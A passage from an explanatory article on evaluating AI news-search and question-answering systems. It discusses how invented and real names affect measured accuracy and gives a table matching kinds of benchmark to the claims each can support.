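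A synthetic test may therefore underestimate how well a search system handles news about famous people and places. It may better predict performance on news about people who were unknown when the model was trained, such as a newly appointed port director. Much real news combines the two, with a new person in a familiar institution, and MemoReason found that accuracy tended to be lowest when about half the names were invented. Testers who want to predict performance on such news should include some questions that mix real and invented names, and report those results separately.

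### Which claim each test can support

No single kind of test covers every step from an unseen event to performance on real news, so which kind to use depends on what the tester wants to claim.

| Kind of test | Example | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events without articles | NeoQA with the articles removed | How often a model can guess the answer | Whether it can use the articles |
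| Invented news with and without a needed fact | NeoQA | Whether a model answers from the text and deflects when a fact is missing | How it handles contradictory or vague reports |
| Records written by a program | *Test of Time*, UnSeenTimeQA | Whether a model can order events and track changes that the text states plainly | Whether it can extract the same events from news |
| The same documents with real and invented names | SynthWorlds | How much familiar names help or hinder | Whether the effect is the same for dated news |
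| Real events in disguise | SocietyBench | How well a model forecasts a story that it probably does not recognise | How well it establishes what has already happened |
| Older real news | *TIME* | How well a model and a search program together handle real reports | How much of the score comes from memory, search or reasoning |
| Real news from after the training cutoff | LiveNewsBench | How well a system finds and uses current news | Whether it is better than a system tested on another month's news |
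| Real events from before the training cutoff, with a pretended cutoff | ExAnte | Whether a model can set aside what it remembers | How well it uses new evidence |
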